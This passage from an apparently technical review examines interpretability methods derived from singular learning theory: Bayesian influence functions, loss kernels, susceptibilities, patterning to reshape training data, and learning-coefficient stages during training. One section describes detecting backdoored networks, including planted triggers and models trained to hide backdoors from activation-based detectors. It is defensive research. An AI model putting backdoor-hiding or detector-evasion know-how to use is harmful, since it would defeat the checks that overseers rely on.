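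The BIF thus detects an effect that the damped formula misses. But its limit is neither 0 nor 1, so in a degenerate model the BIF may not approach the response of any minimum, even with unlimited data. It measures how a distribution over networks responds, and ordinary training may not reproduce that response.

The BIF is also defined at checkpoints where training stopped early. But if the pull towards $w^*$ is weak, it may describe networks some distance from the checkpoint, as in the toy model stopped at $v=0.1$.

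### Tests against retraining

Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF with three other methods on CIFAR-10. They used a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters and retrained it 100 times on random subsets of the training images. The queries were the 10,000 test images. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds and varied the number of training images they scored.

The BIF's linear datamodeling score (LDS) was close to EK-FAC's. It was slightly higher when the two methods scored few training images and slightly lower, within the margin of error, when they scored many. Both methods consistently beat TRAK and gradient similarity (the plain dot product of two gradients). TRAK was at a disadvantage because it normally averages over several trained networks and had only one here.

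Kreer and colleagues are cautious about the BIF's small advantage with few images, which could come from its sensitivity to higher-order effects or from errors in EK-FAC's approximation of the curvature. The damping also differed. They set EK-FAC's damping to $10^{-8}$, while the BIF's settings ($n\beta=200$ and $\gamma=10{,}000$) correspond to damping of 50 in the Laplace approximation. At that level, the linear part of the BIF is close to gradient similarity in every direction with curvature well below 50. Varying EK-FAC's damping would help separate these explanations.

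The scores varied substantially between seeds, with the BIF, EK-FAC and gradient similarity rising and falling together. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is an unreliable test or influence functions in general fail to capture the effect of individual examples. Their printed formula for the LDS ranks the queries within each retrained network, while the standard one ranks the retrained networks for each query. If their code follows the printed formula, a method could score well partly by predicting which images are hard, and the results would not be comparable with other published scores.

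The result for a language model was weaker. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences, and measured the loss on 256 other sequences.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF scored half as well as EK-FAC and worse than a method that ignores curvature. This was its best result from a wide search over sampling settings, so someone who could not check the settings against retraining might do worse. Kreer and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of sampling language models and expect better samplers to close the gap. Another possible reason is that fine-tuning changed every parameter, while the sampler, they say, generally moved only the attention weights in their language experiments.

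### Cost on larger models

Kreer and colleagues compared the running time and memory use of the BIF and EK-FAC on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries, using 2,000 samples of the weights and four A100 GPUs. For the largest models, the BIF was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC and needed the same peak GPU memory. EK-FAC first had to estimate the curvature from a million texts, and the stored result for the largest model took up 41 GiB on disk.

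This comparison covers computing resources, not accuracy. Retraining the larger models would have taken too much computation, so there is no evidence that the fast scores predict the effects of retraining. The only retraining test on a language model used one with 14 million parameters, and the BIF did worse than EK-FAC in that test.

The speed advantage also depends on the task. The BIF requires computing the loss on every training sequence and query at each sample of the weights. With 2,000 samples, scanning the 10 million sequences that Grosse and colleagues searched would take 20 billion loss evaluations. EK-FAC would need only one gradient per sequence after estimating the curvature. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the network was small and estimating the curvature took little time, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

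The BIF is better suited than EK-FAC to small sets of text and to individual tokens. A language model computes a separate loss for each token, so the same samples give the covariance between each training token's loss and each query token's loss. EK-FAC can efficiently score a training token's effect on a whole query, but separating that effect by query token takes much more memory.

In Pythia-2.8B, the losses on "3" and "three" tended to move together, as did those on "objectives", "goals" and "motives". Kreer and colleagues measured this using correlations, which divide each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses so that highly variable tokens don't dominate. These examples show that the method can find related words, but the researchers did not test whether training on one would improve prediction of the other.

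Searching for the highest correlation also turns up accidental matches. With 1,000 independent samples, the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.03. Among a million unrelated examples, the highest correlation would be about 0.15 by chance. Successive SGLD samples are not independent, so the real error is larger.

The BIF and EK-FAC can differ even on whether an example helps. For a photograph of a lemon, pictures of oranges were helpful to the image classifier Inception-v1 according to the BIF, but harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, since oranges may help the network recognize fruit in general but make it harder to tell lemons from oranges. They propose testing this by varying the sampling settings.

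### Mapping which inputs a network treats alike

The covariance of two losses is the same in either direction, and neither example has to come from the training data. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, use it to measure how similarly a network treats two inputs:

$$K(z,z') = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_z,\ell_{z'}\big).$$

For two training examples, this covariance is the negative of the BIF of one example on the other's loss. Iba had earlier studied the matrix of these covariances for conventional statistical models, to summarize how their estimates respond to changes in the data. Adam and colleagues use it to map the inputs of a neural network.

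In the three-point regression, the correlation between the losses on $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ is exactly 1, because the second loss is always four times the first. The loss on $(3,6)$ has a correlation of −0.72 with each of them. The kernel therefore groups the two points on the line $y=x$ and separates them from the third.

Adam and colleagues prove that the covariance is zero when two tasks use separate weights. Suppose losses on task A depend only on the weights $w_A$, and losses on task B only on $w_B$. The total loss is then a sum $L_A(w_A)+L_B(w_B)$, and the squared distance from $w^*$ is also a sum with one term for each set of weights. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the local posterior factors into one distribution for each set. This makes the two sets of weights independent, and therefore the losses on the two tasks are independent too.

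Two losses can depend on the same weight and still have zero covariance if the linear and quadratic contributions cancel, so the converse doesn't hold. The theorem also doesn't apply when a network uses the same weights for several purposes, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that completely separate weights may be unrealistic.

They tested the prediction on a two-layer transformer trained to add and divide modulo 97. Across 10,000 inputs, covariances were close to zero between the two tasks and much larger within each task. A two-dimensional map of the correlations showed a cluster for each task and a small one for divisions of zero. The separation is less surprising because the tasks used separate input vocabularies, which gave each task some weights of its own from the start. Nobody had established how the network computes either operation.

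For Inception-v1, a map of 10,000 ImageNet photographs separated animals from objects, with smaller regions for dogs, birds and musical instruments. The arrangement broadly matched WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its categories. But the loss depends on each photograph's label, so some of this structure may come from how the network represents the labels. Adam and colleagues drew the map without direct links between photographs with the same label, but related labels could still affect it. They recommend the kernel for generating hypotheses, because a correlation doesn't show what causes two losses to move together.

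### Flagging inputs handled in an unusual way

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses these covariances to look for inputs that a network processes abnormally. Its main test is on backdoored networks, which an attacker has trained to behave normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small checkerboard pattern that makes an image classifier answer "airplane".

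The method requires the trained network and a small set of trusted inputs that the network is known to process normally. It samples weights near the trained ones and records the losses on the trusted inputs and on a new input. The correct answer for the new input is unknown, so the method computes that loss against the network's original prediction. It then averages the correlations between the new input's loss and the trusted inputs' losses, and flags the new input if the average is low. For image classifiers, it averages within each class and uses the highest average, because a normal photograph of a dog only has to resemble other photographs of dogs.

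On a standard benchmark of seven attacks on image classifiers across four data sets, Lyons Keenan and colleagues report an average defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method. On language models, they report that the method scored an input with a trigger as more suspicious than a normal one at least 98% of the time, including on models trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that read activations. Preliminary evidence suggests that the method also detects images altered to fool a classifier and images unlike the training data.

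Their explanation uses the Laplace approximation. A backdoor that relied on weights in steep directions of the trusted loss would tend to damage normal performance, so they expect it to depend mainly on flat directions. Behavior on normal inputs depends more on the steep ones. If the gradients of two losses lie along different eigenvectors of the Hessian, the linear part of the covariance between the losses is zero. They confirmed this pattern in a toy model. But a mechanism could reuse the weights of normal processing without changing them, and then it need not depend mainly on flat directions. The strongest results come from deliberately planted backdoors, so it is unclear how well the method would detect unusual mechanisms that arise in ordinary training.

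## Susceptibilities, or which parts of a network respond to which data

A susceptibility measures how an observable's posterior average responds to a small change in the data. The Bayesian influence function is the special case in which the observable is the loss on a query. Baker and colleagues study a network's internal organization using observables that each belong to one component, such as an attention head.

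### The response of a component

Suppose that we shift a language model's training data slightly towards computer code. Code is then the probe distribution, and we write $L'$ for the average loss on it. If a fraction $h$ of the data comes from the probe, the overall loss is $(1-h)L + hL'$. The susceptibility of an observable $\phi$ is the rate at which its posterior average changes with $h$, divided by $n\beta$. By the same covariance identity as before,

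$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi]\,\bigg|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ L'-L).$$

For a component $C$, the observable is the excess loss $K = L(w) - L(w^*)$ when only the weights in $C$ can vary. Averaging $K$ over settings of those weights and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the estimate of the component's restricted LLC. The susceptibility therefore describes, roughly, how a change in the data would tighten or loosen the constraints on that component.

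Estimating it takes two sets of samples. Write $\mathbb{E}_C$ for the average when only the weights in $C$ move and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}$ for the average when every weight moves. Up to a constant factor for each component,

$$\chi_C = -\mathbb{E}_C\big[K\,(L'-L)\big] + \mathbb{E}_C[K]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[L'-L].$$

The second set is necessary because the posterior covers all the weights, so a change in the data also changes how much probability the posterior gives to settings where every weight outside $C$ keeps its trained value.

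Replacing $L'$ with the loss on one token in its context, $\ell_z$, gives a per-token susceptibility, which is the response to weighting that token slightly more and the rest of the data slightly less. Per-token susceptibilities average to zero over the training distribution. Averaging them over any other distribution gives the response to a shift towards that distribution, so researchers don't have to choose the probes in advance. The response matrix $X$ contains the per-token susceptibilities, with a row for each component and a column for each token.

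A linear model shows what the entries mean. Let it predict $y$ as $ua + vb$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent inputs with mean zero and variance one, and $y$ is pure noise. The excess loss is $\tfrac12u^2 + \tfrac12v^2$. Treating each weight as a component, and ignoring the Gaussian term, we get these susceptibilities for three examples, in units of $1/(n\beta)^2$:

| Component | $a=2,\ b=0$ | $a=0,\ b=2$ | $a=2,\ b=2$ |
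|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | −1.75 | +1.25 | −0.75 |
| $v$ | +1.25 | −1.75 | −0.75 |

Extra weight on the example with $a=2$ and $b=0$ constrains $u$ more tightly, so the average excess loss from $u$ falls. The example does not constrain $v$, and it takes weight away from examples that do, which accounts for 0.5 of the +1.25. The other 0.75 arises because the posterior narrows around $u=0$, which gives more probability to the settings used to measure $v$.

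### Recovering the layout of a magnet

The earlier example of a magnet with a wall down the middle used a single spin. Elliott and Murfet also compute a whole response matrix, for a 20-by-20 grid with a wall across its right half only. The wall separates the upper right (region B) from the lower right (region C), while the left half (region A) is open to both. They picked two probe spins in each region and measured how each spin covaries with the total of every region, using 20,000 samples near the critical temperature. The approximate results were:

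| Probe spin | Total of A | Total of B | Total of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, upper half | 25–41 | 15 | 3 |
| In A, lower half | 25–41 | 4 | 13 |
| In B | 11–16 | 25–41 | 0–1 |
| In C | 11–16 | 0–1 | 25–41 |

Ranges in the table cover several probes. Each spin covaries most with its own region. Spins in B hardly covary with C, although the two regions are neighbours on the grid, so something must separate them. Spins in B and C both covary moderately with A, which connects the two regions. The difference between the two probes in A shows which is nearer the top.

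In a network, components take the place of the regions and tokens take the place of the probe spins. The analogy is imperfect because Elliott and Murfet knew where the walls were and chose the regions to match, whereas engineers designed attention heads before training. If a network spreads one computation over parts of several heads, the rows of its response matrix will not correspond to that computation.

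### What remains when the loss is quadratic

Elliott and Murfet also ask which features of the loss surface a susceptibility can detect. They consider a whole network at a minimum with an invertible Hessian $H$. Let $g_z$ and $H_z$ be the gradient and Hessian of one example's loss there, and let $T$ hold the third derivatives of $L$. For large $n\beta$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(K,\ \ell_z - L) \approx \frac{1}{2(n\beta)^2}\Big[\mathrm{tr}\big(H_zH^{-1} - I\big) - g_z^\top H^{-1}\tau\Big], \qquad \tau_i = \sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}\,(H^{-1})_{jk}.$$

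The trace compares the curvature of the example's loss with the average curvature, and it averages to zero over the training data. The remaining term depends on the third derivatives, so it vanishes if the loss is exactly quadratic. Elliott and Murfet conclude that the LLC of a nondegenerate model does not respond to the data at leading order. They therefore treat the structured susceptibilities found in real networks as direct evidence that the third derivatives are nonzero.

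The conclusion about the coefficient is sound because the LLC of such a model is $d/2$ whatever the data. The inference about real networks is weaker. A susceptibility keeps the original loss inside $K$ while the posterior changes, so the trace term remains for individual examples and is of the same order as the third-derivative term. In the linear model above, the loss is exactly quadratic, yet the response matrix clearly separates $u$ from $v$. Structure in the matrix can therefore come from differences in curvature between examples.

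The example's gradient enters the formula only through the third derivatives, so they add information that curvature cannot. In the linear model, the label $y$ affects only the gradient. Every entry in the table is the same whether the model predicts the example well or badly.

### Attention heads in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues studied an existing transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They probed it with thirteen sections of the Pile, including court opinions, patents, medical abstracts, mathematics problems and emails from the energy company Enron, and with a second collection of computer code. They measured responses to mixing 10% of each dataset into the training data, and computed per-token susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each.

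They subtract each head's average from its entries and then interpret the sign. A negative value means that changes to the head that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, so the head appears to help predict the token, which they call "expression". A positive value means that changes that make the token more likely tend to raise the overall loss, so the head appears to hold the token back, which they call "suppression".

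Principal component analysis finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. Baker and colleagues applied it to each layer separately:

| Pattern | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Tokens involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against repeated sequences |
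| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Mainly closing brackets |

All the heads share the first pattern, which Baker and colleagues interpret as the model having learned where words begin and end. The last term in the formula for $\chi_C$ may also contribute to this pattern. It multiplies one number for the head by one number for the token, so by itself it would give every head the same profile over tokens, apart from scale, which standardizing the heads removes. Some of the first pattern may therefore reflect how the whole network responds to perturbation, with no information about individual heads.

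The second pattern separates the induction circuit from the other heads. The circuit consists of two induction heads in the second layer and three heads in the first layer that supply them with information about the previous and current tokens. Baker and colleagues infer that the circuit expresses repeated sequences while the other heads suppress them. This is best read as a difference between heads, because the first pattern is also positive on repeated sequences and accounts for at least fifty times as much variance. An induction head's total response to a token in a repeated sequence may therefore still be positive.

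The third pattern is a rougher match. Five heads stand out in it, and earlier ablation experiments had identified three of them as helping to match brackets. The role of at least one of the other two is unclear.

These comparisons with ablation are the strongest check, because the earlier researchers had labelled the heads without using susceptibilities. The second pattern also recurred in separately trained copies, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores seem to measure more than a token's loss or identity, since their correlation with loss was very small and the same token could have a positive or negative susceptibility depending on its context. However, a preliminary comparison found no simple relation between expression or suppression and the neurons that other researchers have identified as promoting or suppressing particular tokens.

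The sampling settings limit what the method could detect. Baker and colleagues used $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$. By the quadratic formula given earlier, directions with curvature far below 10 then contribute almost nothing to the LLC estimate. The results therefore depend mainly on steep directions and on the effects of small random changes along the other directions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of these settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

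Every component also needs its own sampling run. The per-token measurements used sixteen A100 GPUs for 50 hours each. For larger models, Baker and colleagues report costs of about \$2,000 for one checkpoint of Pythia-410M and \$5,000 for one of Pythia-1.4B. Each model has 384 heads.

### Clusters of tokens

Principal components work well when a few broad patterns dominate, but a larger model may respond to hundreds of narrow ones. Gordon and colleagues therefore looked for groups of tokens with similar columns in the response matrix of Pythia-14M.

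They explain why such groups should form by describing the data as a sum of modes. Next-token probabilities form a table with a row for every context and a column for every possible next token. A singular value decomposition splits this table into modes, each pairing a pattern over contexts with a pattern over next tokens. In a simplified language where a full stop precedes either a capitalized word or a new line, one mode is the average mixture of the two continuations and the other is the contrast between them.

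Each token in context has a loading on every pairing of a context pattern $\alpha$ with a next-token pattern $\beta$. If $s_{\alpha\beta}(z)$ is the loading and $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the vector of the heads' responses to that pairing, then

$$\chi_z = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(z)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi,$$

where $\bar\chi$ makes the average over the data zero. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar statistical reasons have similar loadings, and therefore similar susceptibilities. The converse can fail. A network that hasn't learned some distinction gives the same response on both sides of it, and different loadings can also add up to the same vector. Nobody can compute the modes of real text either, because the true probabilities are unknown, so the link between a particular cluster and a particular mode is a hypothesis.

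To find the clusters, Gordon and colleagues first removed the response that all the heads share, which would otherwise have dominated the distances between tokens. They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with low conductance, which is the number of links that leave a group divided by the total number of link ends in it. A group with 1,000 link ends, 50 of which lead outside, has a conductance of 0.05.

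Many of the 510 resulting clusters separate different uses of the same token. Full stops in decimal numbers fall into a different cluster from those that end sentences. Asterisks used for multiplication are separate from those used for emphasis, and opening brackets after function names are separate from those before multiple-choice answers. Other clusters group different tokens with similar roles, such as "thus" and "therefore", or the endings "'m" and "'ve".

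Gordon and colleagues call all of the clusters interpretable. Low conductance supports only part of that claim, since it shows that a group is separate but not what its members have in common. A label based on reading the members can sound right and still miss what the model responds to. Some of the clustering may also follow from token identity alone, since in seven of a selection of twelve groups that the paper describes, all the members share the same next token. The groups that split one token by its function, or join several tokens, are better evidence of something learned.

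Two comparisons don't rely on anyone's labels in the same way. The first is the overlap with sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier. In the second, Gordon and colleagues measured the conductance of the Pythia-14M clusters in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters remained coherent, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one small network or one sampling run. Since these models share their training data, the result fits the claim that the clusters reflect patterns in the text.

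### Systems with known structure

Nobody has a complete description of how a language model works, so researchers have also studied systems whose structure they already know. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. In a noisy version, the rules involve chance, so they can be changed slightly. Elliott and Murfet summarize a study that proves results about the susceptibilities of these noisy machines.

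The machine has a controller and two subroutines, each responsible for a different class of symbols, so the response matrix divides into blocks. The blocks that pair one subroutine with the other's symbols have rank at most two, so every row in such a block is a weighted sum of the same two patterns, however large the block is. If the two subroutines do the same job with different names for their symbols and states, exchanging them also exchanges the corresponding blocks.

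These theorems show that a program's organization can be recognizable in its susceptibilities. They assume a known structure and derive what the susceptibility matrix looks like. Someone interpreting a network has to infer the structure from the matrix, and a low-rank block could have causes other than a pair of subroutines.

In Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues' study of random grids, the known structure is in the data. The density they vary has an established meaning in physics, so they don't have to name a pattern after looking at the inputs that produce it. But the network still learns its own way of using the density, so knowing the physics isn't enough to determine what any component computes.

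### Patterning, or solving for the data

Researchers can also use the response matrix in reverse, choosing a change in the network and solving for a change in the data that should produce it. The paper *Patterning* introduced this idea under that name. A small change $dq$ in the data changes the posterior averages of the observables by $d\mu = n\beta\,X\,dq$. There are usually far more tokens than observables, so many data changes would have the same effect. The pseudo-inverse $X^+$ picks the smallest:

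$$dq = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,X^+\,d\mu.$$

In the same linear model, suppose we can reweight only the examples with $a=2,\ b=0$ and $a=0,\ b=2$, and leave out common factors. To lower the average for $u$ by 1 and raise the average for $v$ by 1, we add 1/3 to the first example's weight and subtract 1/3 from the second's. To lower both averages by 1, we have to add 2 to both weights, six times as much, because each example partly undoes the other's effect.

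Small errors in estimating weak responses can also cause large errors in the prescribed change. If the matrix's true response in some direction is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.05, the formula prescribes twice the necessary change. Elliott and Murfet recommend adding a positive constant before inverting, much like the damping in influence functions. They also note that the calculation is valid only for small changes, while practical interventions tend to be large.

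*Patterning* tested the method on the induction circuit, using the transformer design that Baker and colleagues had studied. The target was the second pattern in the response matrix. Under the formula, this meant reweighting the tokens with the strongest negative scores on that pattern, which are mostly in repeated sequences. The researchers multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models from scratch for each multiplier.

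Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weight of 0. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and attended more strongly to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. Models trained normally usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The intervention clearly worked, but a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated sequences if predicting them doesn't reduce its loss. Comparing these models with ones trained by reweighting repeated sequences directly, without susceptibilities, would show how much measuring susceptibilities adds.

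In a second experiment, whose outcome was harder to guess, the task was to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data excluded every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Testing the network on the omitted strings shows which method it learned, because a network that counts accepts them all.

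The two observables were the whole network's excess losses around a nesting solution and around a counting solution. Raising the LLC of one solution should favour the other, since a Bayesian learner prefers the lower LLC at equal loss. The researchers looked for training strings whose susceptibilities differed greatly between the two solutions, and found two types. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the running count of closing brackets is higher for much of the string. They generated more strings of each type, added them to the data, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

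| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Favour counting | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" strings | Favour nesting | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 1 means that a model checks nesting, and an accuracy near 0 means that it counts. Both changes moved the models in the intended direction, and with the extra "almost nested" strings all 100 learned to count. Counting and checking nesting both classify the added strings correctly, so the new data didn't rule out either method.

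The LLC estimates support the explanation in only one of the two cases. As planned, the "almost nested" strings raised the coefficient of the nesting solutions and left that of the counting solutions nearly unchanged. The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the coefficient of the counting solutions, but they lowered both coefficients, and that of the nesting solutions fell further. The researchers suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear prediction. They had also replaced the formula's weights with two hand-designed types of string, so the experiment tests whether susceptibilities can be used to find useful examples more than it tests the formula.

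### Debiasing a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied patterning to a much larger network, a reward model. Reward models score a language model's replies, and developers use the scores to train the language model. A reward model learns from pairs of replies in which people or other models have marked one as better. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted replies, even when these are wrong.

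The researchers trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, on 74,508 pairs. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a test in which the model chooses between a correct and an incorrect reply. In the Easy part, the correct reply is longer or more formatted; in the Normal part, the styles match; and in the Hard part, the incorrect reply is longer or more formatted.

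The observables were the average losses on these three parts, so the response matrix had three rows, none of which corresponds to a component of the network. Each entry is a Bayesian influence score averaged over one part of the benchmark. The experiment therefore tests whether influence scores can guide a change to the data, not whether they identify internal structure. The target was a higher loss on the Easy part and a lower loss on the Hard part. The formula gave each training pair a weight, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies in the pairs with negative weights, about 5% of the total.

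They also tried a finer target with fifteen observables, which treats each part separately for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
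| Reweighted, three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The first reweighting raised accuracy on the Hard part by 14.2 points and lowered it on the Easy part by 14.0. Accuracy on the Normal part, where style gives no clue, fell slightly. The new model therefore relies less on style but is no better at recognizing a correct reply. The fifteen-observable version had a better balance on RM-Bench but a larger drop in performance on RewardBench 2.

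Wang and colleagues compare their results with SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features found with sparse autoencoders, without retraining. Its best published gains on the Hard part are 10.3 points, or 13.2 when it finds the features using RM-Bench itself. These gains were measured on other reward models, so they don't show which method is better. A more informative baseline weighted the training pairs only by the difference in length between the replies. It overcorrected, making the model more accurate on the Hard part than on the Easy part, and lowered its RewardBench 2 score much more. The susceptibilities must therefore contain useful information beyond length, although length was the surface feature most strongly correlated with the weights, at −0.23.

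The improvement may be smaller on an independent test. The researchers took both the target and the evaluation from RM-Bench, and chose the settings partly by results on it. They also consulted RewardBench 2 while choosing the settings, so neither benchmark was fully held out.

The average results also hide large differences between subjects. On chat questions, accuracy on the Hard part rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, while on code it barely changed. The worst side effect was a fall in accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy part of safety questions that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs in which the rejected reply was a short refusal, since these teach a reward model to prefer a longer, full answer. They found 2,112 such pairs, and an ablation confirmed that a small class of pairs was largely responsible for the fall. They could make this diagnosis because each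 training pair had its own weight.

The weights from Gemma 2 9B also reduced the bias in versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and had a partial effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights reflect the data as well as the model they came from. Developers could compute the weights once and use them for several models, but weights that work across models are less specific evidence about the inside of any one network.

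## Following learned structure through training

A measurement at a single checkpoint describes the network at that point in training, but does not show when it changed. Developers can save hundreds of checkpoints during a training run, and researchers can repeat the measurement on each one. If the resulting curve turns suddenly, they can compare the timing of that turn with the timing of a change in the network's behaviour.

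Training changes many things at once, so researchers who see a bend in a curve can usually find some behaviour that changed around the same time. A match is stronger evidence if they stated their prediction beforehand.

Singular learning theory suggests that the local learning coefficient (LLC) should rise in steps as the loss falls, if ordinary training makes the same trade-off as a Bayesian learner with a growing data set. This is only an analogy, since taking a training step is not the same as adding a data point.

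### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers. One is a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. The other has about 50,000 parameters and solves linear regression problems through in-context learning. Each input sequence lists pairs of $x$ and $y$ that follow a hidden linear rule. The rule is new for every sequence, so the model has to work it out from the sequence itself to predict the next $y$.

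They smoothed each LLC curve lightly, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and placed a stage boundary wherever the slope came close to zero. These boundaries divided each run into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Model | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
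| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and begins to use position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop, while the LLC falls |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| Language | After 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns to predict zero, the best guess without context |
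| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the sequence |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalization weights go to zero, while the LLC falls |
| Regression | After 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

The evidence for these changes doesn't depend on the LLC. For example, removing the language model's positional information began to raise its loss only in the second stage. Hoogland and colleagues detected the induction heads from their attention patterns.

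Even so, they matched the changes to the stages afterwards. The induction measures came from earlier research, so they had less room to choose a convenient metric, and training runs with different seeds gave similar boundaries. But two of the ten stages had no known counterpart in the model's structure or behaviour. The boundaries also don't cleanly mark when the induction circuit developed. Its heads began to work together in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had visibly changed, and the circuit took two more stages to form.

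The LLC also falls at times during training, which does not fit the simple picture in which it rises in steps. A fall is consistent with the theory, because a solution with a lower LLC and the same loss would have a lower free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation as an open problem. Most of the checkpoints are also not minima of the loss, and the LLC estimates were stable only when the pull towards the trained weights was strong enough.

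### Single heads and temporary solutions

A curve for the whole network may not show a change in one part of it. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), George Wang and colleagues restricted the coefficient to individual heads and to particular kinds of data. According to Elliott and colleagues, this detects how attention heads take on different roles during training. The free-energy formula doesn't predict which head will change or when, so identifying a head's role requires other evidence.

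*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps tokens by their susceptibilities at successive checkpoints, and the maps show the induction circuit forming along with a structure related to counting spaces. Maps like these are useful for finding candidate structures, which researchers then have to test by other means.

Some structure forms during training and is later replaced. Carroll and colleagues studied this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). When the training data contained a moderate number of different regression rules, their transformers first behaved like ridge regression, a general method that works for any linear rule, and then specialized in the rules they had been trained on. Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and complexity. The general solution comes first because it is simpler, but the specialized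 one eventually replaces it because it fits the training data better.

The theory explains the order of the two solutions better than the timing of the switch, which depends on how gradient descent moves between them. The final weights may also retain little trace of a temporary solution, even one the network used for much of its training, which limits what researchers can learn from them.

### Influence that changes sign

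Influence scores can change during training too. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derived a prediction about the Bayesian influence function (BIF), which is minus the covariance between two losses. Suppose the posterior is moving from an old solution to a new one, and the old one still has probability $\pi$. For two examples $i$ and $j$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j) = \text{average covariance within each solution} + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\Delta_j,$$

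where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two solutions' average losses on example $i$. The last term is largest when $\pi$ is one half and disappears when either solution has all the probability.

Suppose the new solution lowers the loss on one example by 0.5 and raises it on another by 0.2, and the covariance within each solution is 0.01. Before and after the transition, the BIF is −0.01, so extra weight on one example lowers the loss on the other. Halfway through, the last term is −0.025 and the BIF is +0.015, so the extra weight raises the loss on the other example.

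This derivation needs a posterior that covers both solutions. In practice, the sampler starts at one checkpoint and the Gaussian term keeps it nearby, so it may never reach the other solution. A measured peak in influence can therefore have a different cause from the one in the derivation.

Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. Such a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones. It first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Each distinction corresponds to a mode in the table that links things to features. A mode of strength $s$ grows in the network as

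$$g(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/g_0},$$

where $g_0$ is its initial strength and $\tau$ sets the timescale. If $g_0 = 0.001$, modes with strengths 4, 2 and 1 reach half their final size at about $1.0\tau$, $1.9\tau$ and $3.5\tau$. The influence of one item on another depends on how far each mode has grown, so it changes as training proceeds.

Giving the dog more weight helped the network learn about the sparrow while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered that learning later, when the network was separating mammals from birds. Influence peaked when the network's internal representations of the groups split apart.

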